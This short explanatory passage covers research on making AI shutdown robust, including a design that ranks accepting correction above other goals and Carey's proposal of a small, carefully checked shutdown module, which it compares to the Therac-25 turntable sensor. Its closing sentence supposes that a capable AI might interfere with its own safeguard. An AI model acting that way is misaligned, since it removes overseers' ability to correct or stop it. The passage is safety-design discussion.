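Some researchers want to make shutdown less dependent on what the machine believes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a design by Aran Nayebi that puts accepting correction ahead of the machine's other goals, so the design does not rely on the machine being uncertain about what people want. Carey suggests aiming for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, carefully checked module works, even if the programmers have made mistakes elsewhere. This resembles the turntable sensor that AECL eventually added to the Therac-25, which worked independently of the main program.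 Unlike the turntable, however, a capable AI might be able to interfere with its safeguard.
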